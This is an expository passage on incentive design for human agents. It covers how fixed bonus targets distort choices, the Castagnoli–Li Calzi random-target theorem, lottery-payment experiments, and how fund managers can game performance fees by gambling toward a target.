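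Hupman and Abbas conclude that a small company in a niche market should set lower targets than a large corporation with many markets to choose from. This assumes both companies draw their projects from the same distribution. A small company with fewer but better projects might need the higher target. If a principal doesn't know how many projects there will be, Hupman and Abbas suggest averaging the value gap over the possible numbers of projects, weighting each number by its probability.

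### Caution calls for a lower one

In simulations with levels of risk aversion from 0 to 1.5, the best target fell steadily as the principal became more cautious. Hupman and Abbas therefore advise organisations to work out their attitude to risk before they set targets. A lower target also makes the agent more cautious, because the agent then demands a higher return for taking on risk.

Beyond a certain level of risk aversion, the reported best target is zero. But the charts start at zero, and a very cautious principal would need a lower target. Such a principal cares mostly about variance, whereas an agent with a target of zero will still accept a high variance if the mean is high enough. The agent comes close to choosing the project with the lowest variance only when the target is far below all the means.

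### When better projects are also riskier

The average value gap grows for low targets and shrinks for high ones when projects with higher means also tend to have higher variances. Hupman and Abbas modelled this tendency with a Gaussian copula, a method of drawing two numbers that tend to rise and fall together. With a strong correlation, the average value gap was close to zero at every target above a critical level, and the best target was lower than in the base case.

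An extreme case makes the pattern easier to understand. If every project's standard deviation equals its mean m, the ratio that the agent maximises is

(m − T)/m = 1 − T/m

With any positive target, projects with higher means are more likely to reach it, so the agent chooses the one that a risk-neutral principal wants. With a target of zero, every project's mean is one standard deviation above the target and every project succeeds 84% of the time, so the agent has no reason to choose the best one. If the target is still zero but the correlation between mean and standard deviation is slightly less than perfect, the chances of success are nearly equal, and the agent looks for projects with unusually little risk for their mean.

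A risk-neutral principal who expects this pattern can therefore set the target a little too high and lose almost nothing, but would lose a lot by setting it near zero. A risk-averse principal can't rely on the same advice, because in the extreme case the agent always chooses the riskiest project.

### From simulated projects to other choices

Hupman and Abbas simulated only normally distributed results and exponential utility functions, but the procedure would work with other distributions and utility functions if given more computation. In practice, it may be harder to find out what kinds of projects an agent is likely to face. They point out that researchers have studied the uncertainties of the stock market closely, while other industries may have no similar research to use.

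The same researchers went on to measure value gaps in engineering, including those that arise in design (Hupman, Abbas and colleagues, 2015, *Calculating value gaps induced by independent requirements, deterministic modeling, and fixed targets*). *Incentives versus value in manufacturing systems* (Cadenbach, Abbas and colleagues, 2015) compared incentives for employees who choose the settings of a high-speed milling machine. Incentives based on rewards led employees to choose the settings that were best for the firm, while those based on penalties increased costs more than fourfold. Some simple incentives can therefore work without the firm revealing its value function, but a firm would need to do the calculation for each process.

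In a related model from *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025), the agent sees exactly what each option is worth to both parties, while the principal knows only the distributions the options are drawn from. The two parties may prefer different options. The paper shows that a suitable threshold guarantees the principal at least half the expected value of the best option.

One way to obtain such a guarantee is to accept the agent's proposal only if its value to the principal reaches a threshold τ, chosen so that at least one option reaches it half the time. The agent proposes an acceptable option if there is one, because otherwise both parties get nothing. Half the time, then, the principal gets at least τ. The principal also gets the full excess over τ of any option that is the only acceptable one, and each option's rivals all fall short at least half the time. The principal's expected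 value is therefore at least

½τ + ½ × (the sum of all the options' expected excesses over τ)

The best option is worth at most τ plus the sum of all the excesses, so this is at least half its expected value.

The guarantee holds however much the agent's preferences differ from the principal's, but it applies to a simpler task, in which the agent's options carry no risk once the agent has seen them and the principal can check a proposal's value before accepting it. A principal who pays a bonus for reaching a fixed target sees only the final result, so the agent earns the same bonus for a lucky result from a bad option as for a good choice.

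## Does an uncertain target remove the distortion?

An uncertain target can remove the distortion completely. Suppose the principal announces how likely each possible target is, the agent chooses an option, and the principal then draws the target T at random. The agent earns the bonus if the result reaches T. The scheme works if the draw is independent of the results and the chance that T is at most x equals the principal's utility for x:

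P(T ≤ x) = U(x)

Here U runs from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best.

To see why, suppose the result turns out to be x. The agent succeeds if T is at most x, and because the draw has nothing to do with the result, this happens with probability U(x). Averaging over the possible results x₁, x₂, … with their probabilities p₁, p₂, … gives

P(X ≥ T) = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … = EU

Each option's chance of success therefore equals its expected utility. Pay still has only two levels, so agents maximise the chance of success whatever their attitude to risk. This leads them to pick the option the principal prefers.

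In the opening example, results range from 0 to 30 million and the principal's utility is the square root of profit. The principal can draw a number r between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and set the target at 30r² million. A profit of 5 million then reaches the target 41% of the time, 11 million reaches it 61% of the time, and 30 million always does. Option A succeeds 61% of the time and option B 76% of the time, the same as their expected utilities. The agent therefore chooses B, which it rejected under the fixed target of 10 million.

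The contract uses the slope of the utility function as the target's probability density, so it averages the success chances at all possible targets, as expected utility does. It therefore works even for sets of options where no fixed target works, such as L, M and N. A target drawn evenly between 0 and 1 gives L a 74% chance of success and M and N 50% each.

The principal also needs to know much less than with a fixed target. In the shop that orders perishable stock, the right fixed target depended on demand. Suppose instead that a risk-neutral principal draws the target uniformly between a loss of 8,000 and a profit of 12,000. If demand can be anything up to 1,000 units, the agent does best to order 600, and if it can be anything up to 2,000, the agent does best to order 1,200. Each order is also best for the principal, who doesn't need to know which case applies. The agent has no reason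 to understate forecasts, since the principal doesn't use them.

### Where the theorem comes from

Castagnoli and Li Calzi proved the theorem for options with known probabilities in *Expected Utility without Utility* (a 1995 working paper, published in a journal in 1996). They wanted to state expected utility theory without assuming that people attach measurable amounts of utility to results. In their version, the difference in utility between two results is the chance that the target lies between them.

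Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended the theorem to Savage's theory, in which the probabilities are the chooser's own beliefs. So nobody could tell from a person's choices whether that person maximises expected utility or the chance of reaching an independent uncertain target. They note that Borch developed a closely related approach in 1968, and that Berhold used a similar insight in 1973 to estimate certain equivalents. LiCalzi (1998), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, says that Borch, Berhold, and Castagnoli and Li Calzi worked independently of one another.

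If the theorem is meant to describe how people choose, we need to know where the target comes from. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it might be what a person expects to get by walking away from the choice, an uncertain minimum that the person needs, or a standard of what is fair to expect. They admit that none of these fully convinces them. This problem doesn't arise in delegation, because the principal sets the target.

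### How the distribution expresses an attitude to risk

The more cautious the principal, the more often the target should be low. The table shows where the target should fall for four principals in the opening example, and how often each option then succeeds. The last principal has exponential utility with a risk aversion of 0.18 per million.

| Principal's utility | Target from 0 to 10 | Target from 10 to 20 | Target from 20 to 30 | A succeeds | B succeeds |
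|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of profit (risk-seeking) | 11% | 33% | 56% | 13% | 61% |
| Profit itself (risk-neutral) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 37% | 67% |
| Square root of profit | 58% | 24% | 18% | 61% | 76% |
| Exponential (very cautious) | 84% | 14% | 2% | 87% | 84% |

The last principal really does prefer A, and the agent chooses it.

For a risk-averse principal, the utility function flattens as profit rises, so higher targets are less likely than lower ones. Castagnoli and Li Calzi compare this to a belief in Murphy's Law, in which the worst results are the most likely targets. If the most likely target lies in the middle of the range, the utility function is S-shaped. LiCalzi notes that prospect theory assumes the same shape for gains and losses. If targets just below the most likely one are more probable than those just above it, losses also weigh more than equal gains.

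Uncertainty alone therefore does not remove the distortion. If the target is drawn evenly between 8 and 11 million, A always reaches it and B reaches it 60% of the time, just as with a fixed target of 10 million. The target's distribution has to spread over the results that matter to the principal.

When a target is spread correctly, some errors in setting it do not change the agent's choice. If the risk-neutral principal makes every target 3 million too high, the success chances of A and B both fall by 10 percentage points, and the agent still chooses B. Castagnoli and Li Calzi prove that only linear utility makes the reduction the same for every option. With exponential utility, the reductions differ but the ranking stays the same, as long as no result falls below the lowest target. By contrast, raising a fixed target from 10 to 13 million reverses the agent's choice.

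### Paying the bonus by lottery

The principal can get the same effect without a target. After seeing the result x, the principal holds a lottery that pays the bonus with probability U(x). The agent's chance of the bonus is then the same as with the uncertain target.

This version doesn't require outcomes to be numbers. In the umbrella example, the first walker's utilities were 0 for getting wet, 5 for staying dry with the umbrella and 10 for staying dry with free hands. If the agent wins the reward with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively, taking the umbrella gives a 50% chance of the reward and leaving it at home gives 40%. The second walker's utilities of 2, 4 and 8 rescale to probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 1. Taking the umbrella then gives a 33% chance and leaving it gives 40%, so the agent makes the right choice for both walkers.

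Experimental economists use this method because many theories' predictions depend on people's attitudes to risk, which experimenters usually can't observe. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), an early version of a study later published with Kirchkamp, credits Smith with proposing payment in lottery tickets in 1961. Roth and Malouf proposed it independently and used it in 1979. Each ticket adds the same amount to the chance of winning a prize, so subjects should act as if they were risk-neutral about tickets.

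Joyce Berg and three co-authors showed in 1986 that an experimenter can also induce other attitudes to risk by making the chance of winning rise along a curve. Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, give an example in which subjects earn up to 2 "francs" and then win a prize with probability (francs/2)². A guaranteed 1 franc gives a 25% chance of the prize, while a coin toss between 0 and 2 francs gives 50%, so even someone who hates risking money should prefer the coin toss.

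### Whether people respond to it

The 1986 experiment induced the risk preferences it was designed to induce. Subjects chose between pairs of bets with the same average and different variances. Those whose chance of winning followed a risk-averse curve mostly chose the safer bet, in some pairs unanimously, and those with a risk-seeking curve nearly always chose the riskier one. When subjects named selling prices for bets, the first group asked for less than the bet's average and the second for more, and the gap between price and average grew with the variance.

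Berg and colleagues also pooled data from three studies of auctions. In each auction, the highest of four bidders won and paid their bid. In theory, risk-neutral bidders bid three quarters of what the item is worth to them, and risk-averse bidders bid more, with the excess growing as the item's value rises. The last column shows how fast the excess grew.

| Payment | Earlier experience | Growth of the excess per unit of value |
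|---|---|---|
| Money | Various | 0.107 |
| Tickets | Auctions for money | 0.110 |
| Tickets | None | 0.054 |
| Tickets | The same auctions for tickets | 0.007 |
| Tickets | Simpler auctions for tickets | −0.011 |

In the simpler auctions the winner paid only the second-highest bid, so the best bid was the item's full value whatever the others did. Subjects could learn how the tickets worked without also having to learn a strategy. People who had already bid for money hardly changed their behaviour when they switched to tickets. That is discouraging for a company that wants to introduce a random target, because its managers will have years of experience with ordinary pay.

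In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (1995; journal version 1999), Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink paid one group in tickets and another in money for choosing between lotteries and valuing them. The ticket group departed further from risk neutrality, and the difference grew when subjects had easy access to each lottery's average and a measure of its spread. A failure to calculate averages therefore can't be the whole explanation.

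Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, designed a simpler test in which each subject chose between lotteries and had no opponents. They found a shift towards risk neutrality, which also appeared when subjects made several choices and the experimenters paid for one at random. In a later paper they object to the auction evidence because it relies on strong assumptions about how bidders respond to one another.

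In *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries* (2014), Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues paid 65 people in money and 61 in chances of a prize for estimating the share of red balls in a cage. The two groups' average estimates differed by only 2 percentage points, which was not significant. But theory predicted almost no difference in this task, so the result shows only that paying in chances did no noticeable harm.

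Oechssler and Sofianos give the clearest picture of the failures. Each of 119 people in Heidelberg earned tokens, and each token added one percentage point to the chance of winning 5 euros. In one task they chose among four coin tosses:

| Tokens for heads | Tokens for tails | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 52 | 28 | 40 |
| 72 | 16 | 44 |
| 84 | 0 | 42 |

Everyone should have chosen the third option. Only 34% did, while 58% chose one of the first two. In another task, subjects went through ten pairs of lotteries in which the riskier lottery gradually became more attractive. Of the 110 who gave consistent answers, 17% switched to the riskier lottery at the right point, and only 11 people got both tasks right. The switching points did not differ significantly from those of 947 people who had done the second task for money in the same laboratory. In the published version, Kirchkamp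 and colleagues added a statistical model, which gave modest evidence of a slight shift towards risk neutrality. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* reports a more positive result, that lottery payments can induce chosen preferences in the same kind of task.

Mistakes cost the Heidelberg subjects very little. Choosing the certain 38 tokens lowered a subject's chance of winning 5 euros by 6 percentage points, a loss worth 30 cents, and this mattered only half the time because a coin toss decided which task counted. Switching one pair too late in the other task cost less than one cent on average. A manager with a bonus of 300,000 at stake has much more reason to work out the odds. But under a random target, the manager has to combine the odds of the results with the odds of the target, a step many subjects seem to get wrong. The laboratory mistakes are therefore a stronger objection to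 this scheme than to the simple bonus. A principal who relies on it would do well to give the agent a table showing the chance of success for each possible result, and some practice using it.

### Targets that move with the results

Companies rarely choose targets at random, but many use uncertain targets such as a stock index or a competitor's growth. These usually violate the theorem's independence condition.

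Suppose an index is equally likely to return anything from 0 to 20%. Fund P always returns one percentage point more than the index, and fund Q returns 15% for certain. A risk-neutral principal prefers Q.

| Fund | Average return | Chance of matching the actual index | Chance of reaching an independent draw from 0 to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11% | 100% | 55% |
| Q | 15% | 75% | 75% |

An agent who has to match the actual index chooses P, which costs the principal an average of 4 percentage points a year. If the target is instead an independent draw from the same distribution, the agent chooses Q.

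The proof fails for the actual index because the chance of success now depends on which fund produced the return. Fund P returns 1% only when the index has returned nothing, so a 1% return from P always earns the bonus. A 15% return from Q earns it only 75% of the time. A principal who prefers more to less cannot have a utility function that values 1% above 15%.

A principal who likes the index as a standard could set the target by drawing one of the index's past returns at random. If returns in different years are independent, this would preserve the range of likely targets while removing the link between the target and the fund's current return.

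Some correlations between target and result are harmless or even useful. Bordley and LiCalzi consider someone who cares about returns after inflation. If the principal draws a target for the real return and then adds the year's inflation, the target is correlated with the fund's nominal return. But the agent succeeds exactly when the real return reaches the real target, and those two can still be independent.

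They also show that the principal can move the target part of the way towards the result without affecting the agent's choice, because the move never changes whether the agent earns the bonus. Suppose the draw is 10. If the result is 14 and the principal raises the target halfway, to 12, the agent still succeeds. If the result is 6 and the principal lowers the target halfway, to 8, the agent still fails.

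### Choosing the range of targets

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the scheme requires a utility function with an upper and a lower limit. Linear utility has neither if profits can take any value, and exponential utility has no lower limit for a risk-averse principal. Castagnoli and Li Calzi reply that any realistic set of results is limited, so it is enough to rescale the part of the utility function that covers those results. Within that range, the agent then has the attitude to risk that the principal wants.

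A range of targets that is too narrow brings back part of the original problem. Project J brings in 85 or 75, and project K brings in 85 or loses 1,000. If a risk-neutral principal draws targets evenly from 0 to 500, a loss of 1,000 counts the same as a result of 0. J then meets the target 16.8% of the time and K 15.6%, although K's average is 86 lower. If the targets are drawn from −1,000 to 500, the chances are 72.3% and 66.5%, and the gap between them reflects the full difference in averages.

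Too wide a range of targets weakens the agent's incentive. When the risk-neutral principal uses targets from 0 to 30 million, choosing B over A raises the agent's chance of reaching the target by 30 percentage points, which is worth 90,000 on average if the bonus is 300,000. When the targets range from a loss of 300 million to a profit of 300 million, the chance rises by only 1.5 points, worth 4,500 on average. An agent who finds A more convenient might then choose A anyway.

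### Several results at once

When the principal cares about more than one result, separate random targets may not match the principal's utility function. Suppose profit and safety can each be good or poor. The principal's utility is 1 if both are good, 0.7 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. The principal draws a target for each and pays the bonus if the agent meets both.

For an agent with good profit and poor safety to have a 70% chance of the bonus, a poor safety result must meet the safety target at least 70% of the time. For an agent with poor profit and good safety to have the same chance, a poor profit result must meet the profit target at least 70% of the time. Poor results then meet both targets at once at least 40% of the time, so an agent with two poor results would earn the bonus at least that often, although it should never earn it.

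*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* finds that separate targets work for certain well-known classes of utility function. More flexible rules about which targets the agent has to meet cover more cases, but not all of them. The lottery version doesn't have this limitation, because the principal can pay the bonus with probability 0.7 when one result is good.

### Luck and trust

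A random target makes the agent's pay depend on a draw unrelated to the agent's work. An agent who delivers a guaranteed 11 million always earns the bonus when the target is fixed at 10 million, but earns it only 37% of the time under the risk-neutral principal's random target. Agents who dislike risk may demand higher pay to compensate.

The draw can also reward the wrong person. Suppose one manager makes a profit of 20 million, another makes 5 million, and the principal draws a separate target for each between 0 and 30 million. The first misses their target a third of the time and the second reaches theirs a sixth of the time, so only the less profitable manager gets a bonus in one case out of 18. Drawing a single target for both prevents this and leaves each manager's chances unchanged.

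Agents must also believe that the draw is fair, since a principal avoids paying the bonus whenever the target is too high. In the Heidelberg experiment, subjects rolled the dice themselves. Harrison and colleagues had a randomly chosen participant check the draw that determined the number of red balls, and kept the drawn number in an envelope on the laboratory wall until everyone had answered. A company could likewise seal the target before the agent chooses, but an agent who found out the target would again maximise the chance of reaching a fixed number.

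### Replacing the draw with a staircase of bonuses

If the agent is risk-neutral, the principal doesn't need the random draw. A bonus b paid with probability U(x) is worth b × U(x) to such an agent, so the principal can pay that amount for certain. If the principal is also risk-neutral, this pay rises linearly with the result. A series of small bonuses at different thresholds approximates the same pay schedule.

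Suppose the principal divides the bonus into n equal parts and places the thresholds where utility equals

1/(2n), 3/(2n), 5/(2n), …, (2n − 1)/(2n)

The share of the bonus that the agent earns is then the utility of the result, rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/n. Rounding changes the utility by at most 1/(2n), so an option's expected share of the bonus is within 1/(2n) of its expected utility. The option the agent chooses can therefore fall short of the principal's best option by at most 1/n in expected utility. With ten steps, the loss can't exceed 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

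The table shows the expected share of the bonus for the principal with square-root utility:

| Number of steps | Thresholds (millions) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.9 and 16.9 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.8, 7.5 and 20.8 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 10 | From 0.1 to 27.1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Exact utility | – | 0.61 | 0.76 |

One step is an ordinary fixed target, and the agent wrongly chooses A. Two steps are already enough to make the agent choose B.

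The staircase removes the chance involved in drawing a target, but the agent's own attitude to risk matters again because there are now more than two levels of pay. Suppose the choice is between a certain 17 million and B, which the principal with square-root utility values the same as a certain 17.5 million. The manager has base pay of 100,000 and a bonus of up to 300,000, and also has square-root utility for money. If the staircase has so many steps that pay follows the principal's utility curve exactly, the manager earns about 326,000 from the certain 17 million. B pays the manager either 400,000 or about 222,000, which this manager values the same as a certain 323,000, so the manager turns B down. The pay scale already reflects the principal's risk aversion, and the manager's own risk aversion adds to it. With a random target, B succeeds 76% of the time and the certain 17 million 75%,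 so the same manager chooses B.

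## What happens if the agent can keep gambling until the target is reached?

So far the agent has made one choice from a fixed set and then waited for the result. Many agents can keep betting and design their own bets. A fund manager who is just short of the target in November can still bet in December, and can use financial options and borrowed money to build a bet with almost any distribution of payoffs.

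### How far fair bets can go

Suppose the agent holds an amount x and needs a larger amount T. It can make any number of bets, but it can't lose more than x in total, and each bet must be fair, meaning that it doesn't change the agent's expected holdings.

Let Y be the final amount. Its average is x, because every bet is fair. Y is at least T when the agent succeeds and never below zero when the agent fails, so its average is also at least T × P(Y ≥ T). It follows that

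P(Y ≥ T) ≤ x/T

This is Markov's inequality. The agent can reach the limit by staking everything on one bet that pays T with probability x/T and nothing otherwise.

An agent with 100 and a target of 110 can take a gamble that has a 91% chance of reaching the target and a 9% chance of losing everything. Without the gamble, the agent would certainly miss the bonus. A risk-neutral principal loses nothing on average, apart from paying the bonus more often. A principal with square-root utility values the gamble the same as a certain 90.9, about 9 less than the original 100.

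The chance of success depends on how much the agent can lose. If the worst possible result is m instead of zero, the same argument gives a limit of (x − m)/(T − m):

| Worst possible result | Best chance of turning 100 into 110 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 83.3% |
| 0 | 90.9% |
| −100 | 95.2% |
| −900 | 99.0% |

An agent who can run up large debts in the principal's name can therefore be almost sure of the bonus.

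### Why a good record proves little

An investor who sees a fund beat the market by 10% can't tell whether the manager has skill or has won a bet with a 91% chance of success. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how to construct such a bet. A manager with a fund of 100 sells options that pay 110 if an event with probability 1/11 occurs. Buyers will pay 10 for these options, so the fund now holds 110, exactly enough to cover the payout. If the event doesn't occur, the fund has grown by 10%, and if it does, the fund has nothing left.

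In Foster and Young's example, a fictional manager called Oz starts a fund with $100 million. Each year he sells options on an event that has a 10% chance of happening and keeps the money in government bonds that yield 4%. In a year without a payout, the fund earns about 15.5%. Oz charges the usual 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the bond rate. Over five years, he can expect more than $19 million in fees, and the fund has a 59% chance of never crashing.

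The same method can imitate any record of returns above a benchmark. To multiply the fund by k₁ in the first year, k₂ in the second and so on, relative to the benchmark, the manager must win a bet each year with probabilities 1/k₁, 1/k₂ and so on. The chance of producing the whole record is

1/(k₁ × k₂ × …)

which is the x/T limit again, with the target equal to the fund's total growth relative to the benchmark. Foster and Young calculate this chance for several records:

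| Yearly return above the benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

More frequent reports don't help the investor, because the manager's chance of surviving the year depends only on total growth. A manager who reports daily makes a smaller bet each day and has the same chance.

Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, consider an investor who initially thinks a manager is equally likely to be talented or not, and who then sees the manager beat the market by 8% every year. Even if a talented manager could do this without fail, the investor would need about 38 years of such results to be 95% sure that the manager is talented.

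*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) uses the x/T limit as a statistical test. An unskilled manager has at most a 5% chance of growing a fund twentyfold relative to the market, so an investor who wants to rule out luck at the usual 5% level should ask for twentyfold growth. This test is much stricter than the standard t-test, which can miss the risk of a large loss that hasn't happened yet. The paper illustrates this with an invented fund that holds the S&P 500 share index and gambles for an extra 2% every six months, with about a one in fifty chance of bankruptcy each time. The t-test put the probability of such a record without skill below 0.00001, while the Markov test gave 0.14.

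Changing when or how the manager is paid doesn't solve the problem either. Noe and Young consider a trader who gambles for an extra 5% a year and earns a fifth of any gain over the market. After five good years, the trader has earned 5% of the initial fund if the bank pays annually, or about 5.5% if it pays once at the end, because the gains have compounded. After allowing for the chance of a crash, both schemes are worth about 4.3% on average, so paying at the end gives a risk-neutral trader no less reason to gamble.

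An investor could instead require managers to put their own money in the fund. This wouldn't deter a risk-neutral manager, because a fair gamble leaves the average value of that money unchanged. A risk-averse manager would gamble less, though Foster and Young point out that a manager can cancel out the stake with private trades.

Penalties seem more promising, because they break the assumption that the manager has nothing to lose. Suppose each manager must deposit 10 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can earn 3% above the benchmark for ten years could have made 3.44 million by investing the deposit privately, and so will open the fund only if the fees exceed 3.44 million. An unskilled manager who imitates this record collects the fees with probability 0.744 and loses the deposit with probability 0.256. For a risk-neutral manager, that is worthwhile if

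0.744 × fees > 0.256 × 10 million

which again requires fees above 3.44 million. Foster and Young prove that the two conditions always coincide, so any penalty that keeps out unskilled risk-neutral managers keeps out the skilled ones too. A penalty could still separate them if the unskilled managers were more afraid of losing the deposit.

The later journal article, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. Postponing bonuses or reclaiming them after losses will not stop the gaming unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies.

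### When the odds are unfavourable

Fair bets are an idealisation, because casinos keep a share of each stake and traders pay commissions. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied the gambler's problem in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. In Shepp's (2009) retelling, the gambler owes money to the mafia, who will kill anyone who doesn't repay in full. Like an agent with a fixed target, this gambler gains nothing from coming close.

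Dubins and Savage proved that when the casino offers only one kind of bet, at unfavourable odds, no strategy gives the gambler a better chance of reaching the target than bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. If the gambler has 100, the target is 110 and a winning bet doubles the stake, the first stake is 10. After a loss the gambler has 90 and stakes 20, and after another loss has 70 and stakes 40. After a third loss the gambler stakes the remaining 30.

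On an American roulette wheel, a bet on red wins 18 times in 38. Three ways of playing until the gambler has either 110 or nothing compare as follows:

| Strategy | Chance of reaching 110 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 89.0% | 41 |
| Stake 10 each time | 85.4% | 115 |
| Stake 1 each time | 34.9% | 1,171 |

The last column explains the middle one. On average the casino keeps 1/19 of every stake, and the gambler ends with either 110 or nothing, so

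110 × P(success) = 100 − (average total staked)/19

The best strategy is therefore the one that bets the least in total. If the bets were fair, the casino would keep nothing on average, and all three strategies would succeed 91% of the time.

A wider choice of odds improves the gambler's chances slightly. *Optimal Strategy for the Vardi Casino with Interest Payments* (2012) considers a casino that offers every possible odds at the same average loss per unit staked. Suppose the gambler makes tiny bets, each at odds just long enough for one win to bring the total to 110. If the casino keeps an average of 1/19 of each stake, this strategy succeeds 89.7% of the time. It beats bold play on red because the gambler's bets add up to only about 26 on average.

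Bold play isn't always best if the rules change. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that staking as much as the rules allow need not be optimal if the casino limits each stake to 30 when the target is 110. In another variant, the gambler's debt grows with every bet. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos in the presence of inflation* reports a finding by Chen, Shepp and Zame that bold play can then stop being optimal, even though growing debt seems to favour speed and therefore bold play.

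When the odds are unfavourable, the agent's gambling loses the principal money on average. The roulette player who follows bold play loses about 2 of the original 100 on average, and a principal who owned the money would bear that loss even if they didn't mind risk. Trading costs give the agent a reason to bet less often, but the bets it still makes are large.

### A favourable market and a deadline

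If the odds favour the gambler, small bets are more likely to reach the target. *Continuous-Time Red and Black* proves this for a gambler who can bet continuously. On a roulette wheel where red won 20 times in 38, a gambler who staked 1 at a time on red would fail to turn 100 into 110 about once in 58,000 attempts. But this would take about 190 bets on average, and most bonus contracts have a deadline.

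Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, found the strategy that gives an investor the best chance of reaching a fixed amount by a fixed date. In the simplest case, the investor can hold shares or a safe asset and can trade continuously. Let x be what the investor's money would grow to by the deadline in the safe asset, and T the target. The best attainable chance of success is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(x/T) + θ√t)

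Here t is the number of years left, Φ is the normal probability used in earlier sections, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.909) is 1.335, because a normal variable has a 90.9% chance of being less than 1.335 standard deviations above its mean. θ is the amount by which the average yearly return on shares exceeds the safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of the return. If θ is zero, shares are a fair bet and the formula reduces to x/T.

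Suppose that the safe rate is zero and that shares return 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, so that θ is 0.3. An investor with 100, one year and a target of 110 then has a chance of

Φ(1.335 + 0.3) = Φ(1.635) = 94.9%

The chance is higher with more time and lower with a more distant target:

| Target | Fair bets | Shares, one year | Shares, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 91% | 95% | 98% |
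| 200 | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| 400 | 25% | 35% | 50% |

The optimal plan pays exactly the target of 110 at some final share prices and nothing at the others. Suppose the investor can buy a separate claim for each possible share price at the deadline, which pays out only if shares end at that price. A claim that pays more than 110 wastes money because 110 is enough for success, and so does one with a smaller but nonzero payout, because it still leaves the investor short.

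A payout of 110 at every possible share price would cost 110. The investor has only 100, so they must leave out some share prices. Option prices weight the possible share prices as if shares earned only the safe rate. Since shares actually earn more on average, claims on low share prices cost more relative to their true probability than claims on high ones. The investor therefore leaves out the lowest share prices, in this example those below about 75% of today's price. The remaining claims cover 90.9% of cases by the market's weights, but 94.9% in fact, because the true distribution is 0.3 standard deviations higher.

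An investor who bought shares and held them for the year would reach 110 only 39% of the time, but would have 106.2 on average, against 104.4 under Browne's plan. If shares fell by 30%, the investor would still have 70, whereas the plan would leave nothing. A manager who gets a bonus for reaching 110 would choose the plan, while a principal who is at all averse to risk would almost certainly prefer the shares.

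The manager doesn't need to buy options, because continuous trading in shares gives the same result. The manager starts with about 90 in shares. If the fund falls to 55 with a month left, the plan requires about 760 in shares, almost fourteen times the value of the fund. A ban on borrowing would rule out such positions and lower the manager's chance of success, but the principal would have to monitor the account to enforce the ban.

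### How gambling changes a pay scheme

The same reasoning applies to any pay scheme, not only to a bonus at a single target. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, study an agent who works, then privately sees the output, x. Before the principal sees anything, the agent can add any gamble that keeps the average at x. The principal pays according to the final result.

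Let v(y) be the agent's utility from the pay for a final result y. By gambling between a worse result a and a better one z, the agent can get an average utility of

(1 − p) × v(a) + p × v(z)

where p is the probability that makes the gamble fair, so that (1 − p)a + pz = x. The best average attainable in this way, over all choices of a and z, is the concave closure of v at x. On a graph, it is the height at x of a string stretched tightly over the curve v. Where the string touches the curve, the agent has nothing to gain from gambling. Where it runs above the curve, the agent gambles between the two points at which it touches.

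Gambles with more than two possible results can't do better. The agent's utility is never above the string, and a fair gamble can't raise the average height along the string because the string never bends upwards.

When an agent receives a bonus b for reaching target T, can gamble freely and cannot end up below zero, the expected bonus from a current result x is b × x/T up to the target and b beyond it. The contract therefore works like a commission paid at a constant rate up to a cap. With a bonus of 300,000 at 10 million, a manager who has produced 5 million can expect 150,000 by gambling, and each further million up to 10 million adds 30,000.

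This also changes how the agent chooses among options. If the agent can gamble after seeing an option's result, a result of x below the target still leads to success with probability x/T. For the three options in the opening example, the chances of success become:

| Option | Average | Target 10 | Target 12 | Target 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 100% | 92% | 37% |
| B | 20 | 80% | 77% | 67% |
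| D | 2.4 | 20% | 20% | 8% |

With a target of 12, the agent no longer has a reason to take D over A, because a certain 11 now gives it a 92% chance of the bonus. But it also prefers A to B, which it didn't when it couldn't gamble. At a target of 30, which no option can exceed, each option's chance of earning the bonus is its average divided by 30, so the agent ranks the options as a risk-neutral principal would. It also ranks options L, M and N this way at a target of 1, although no fixed target produced that ranking when it couldn't gamble.

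Free gambling can thus lead the agent to choose a better option, but the principal then bears the risk of the gamble. Under a target of 30, B with gambling pays 30 million with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise. The average is still 20 million, but a principal with square-root utility values it the same as a certain 13.3 million, down from 17.5 million without the gamble.

Barron and colleagues prove that the principal never does better by letting the agent gamble, as long as neither party likes risk. The principal can instead offer pay that gives the agent the utility of the stretched string. The agent then has the same reason to work and no reason to gamble. Take the manager with base pay of 100,000, a bonus of 300,000 at 10 million and square-root utility for money. After producing 5 million, this manager would toss a coin for the bonus, and the principal would pay 250,000 in total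 on average. A certain 225,000 would leave the manager equally satisfied, so the principal would save 25,000 on average and avoid an even chance of losing the 5 million. If the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, Barron and colleagues find that the principal does best with pay that rises in a straight line with the result.

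## If fixed targets distort choices, why do principals use them?

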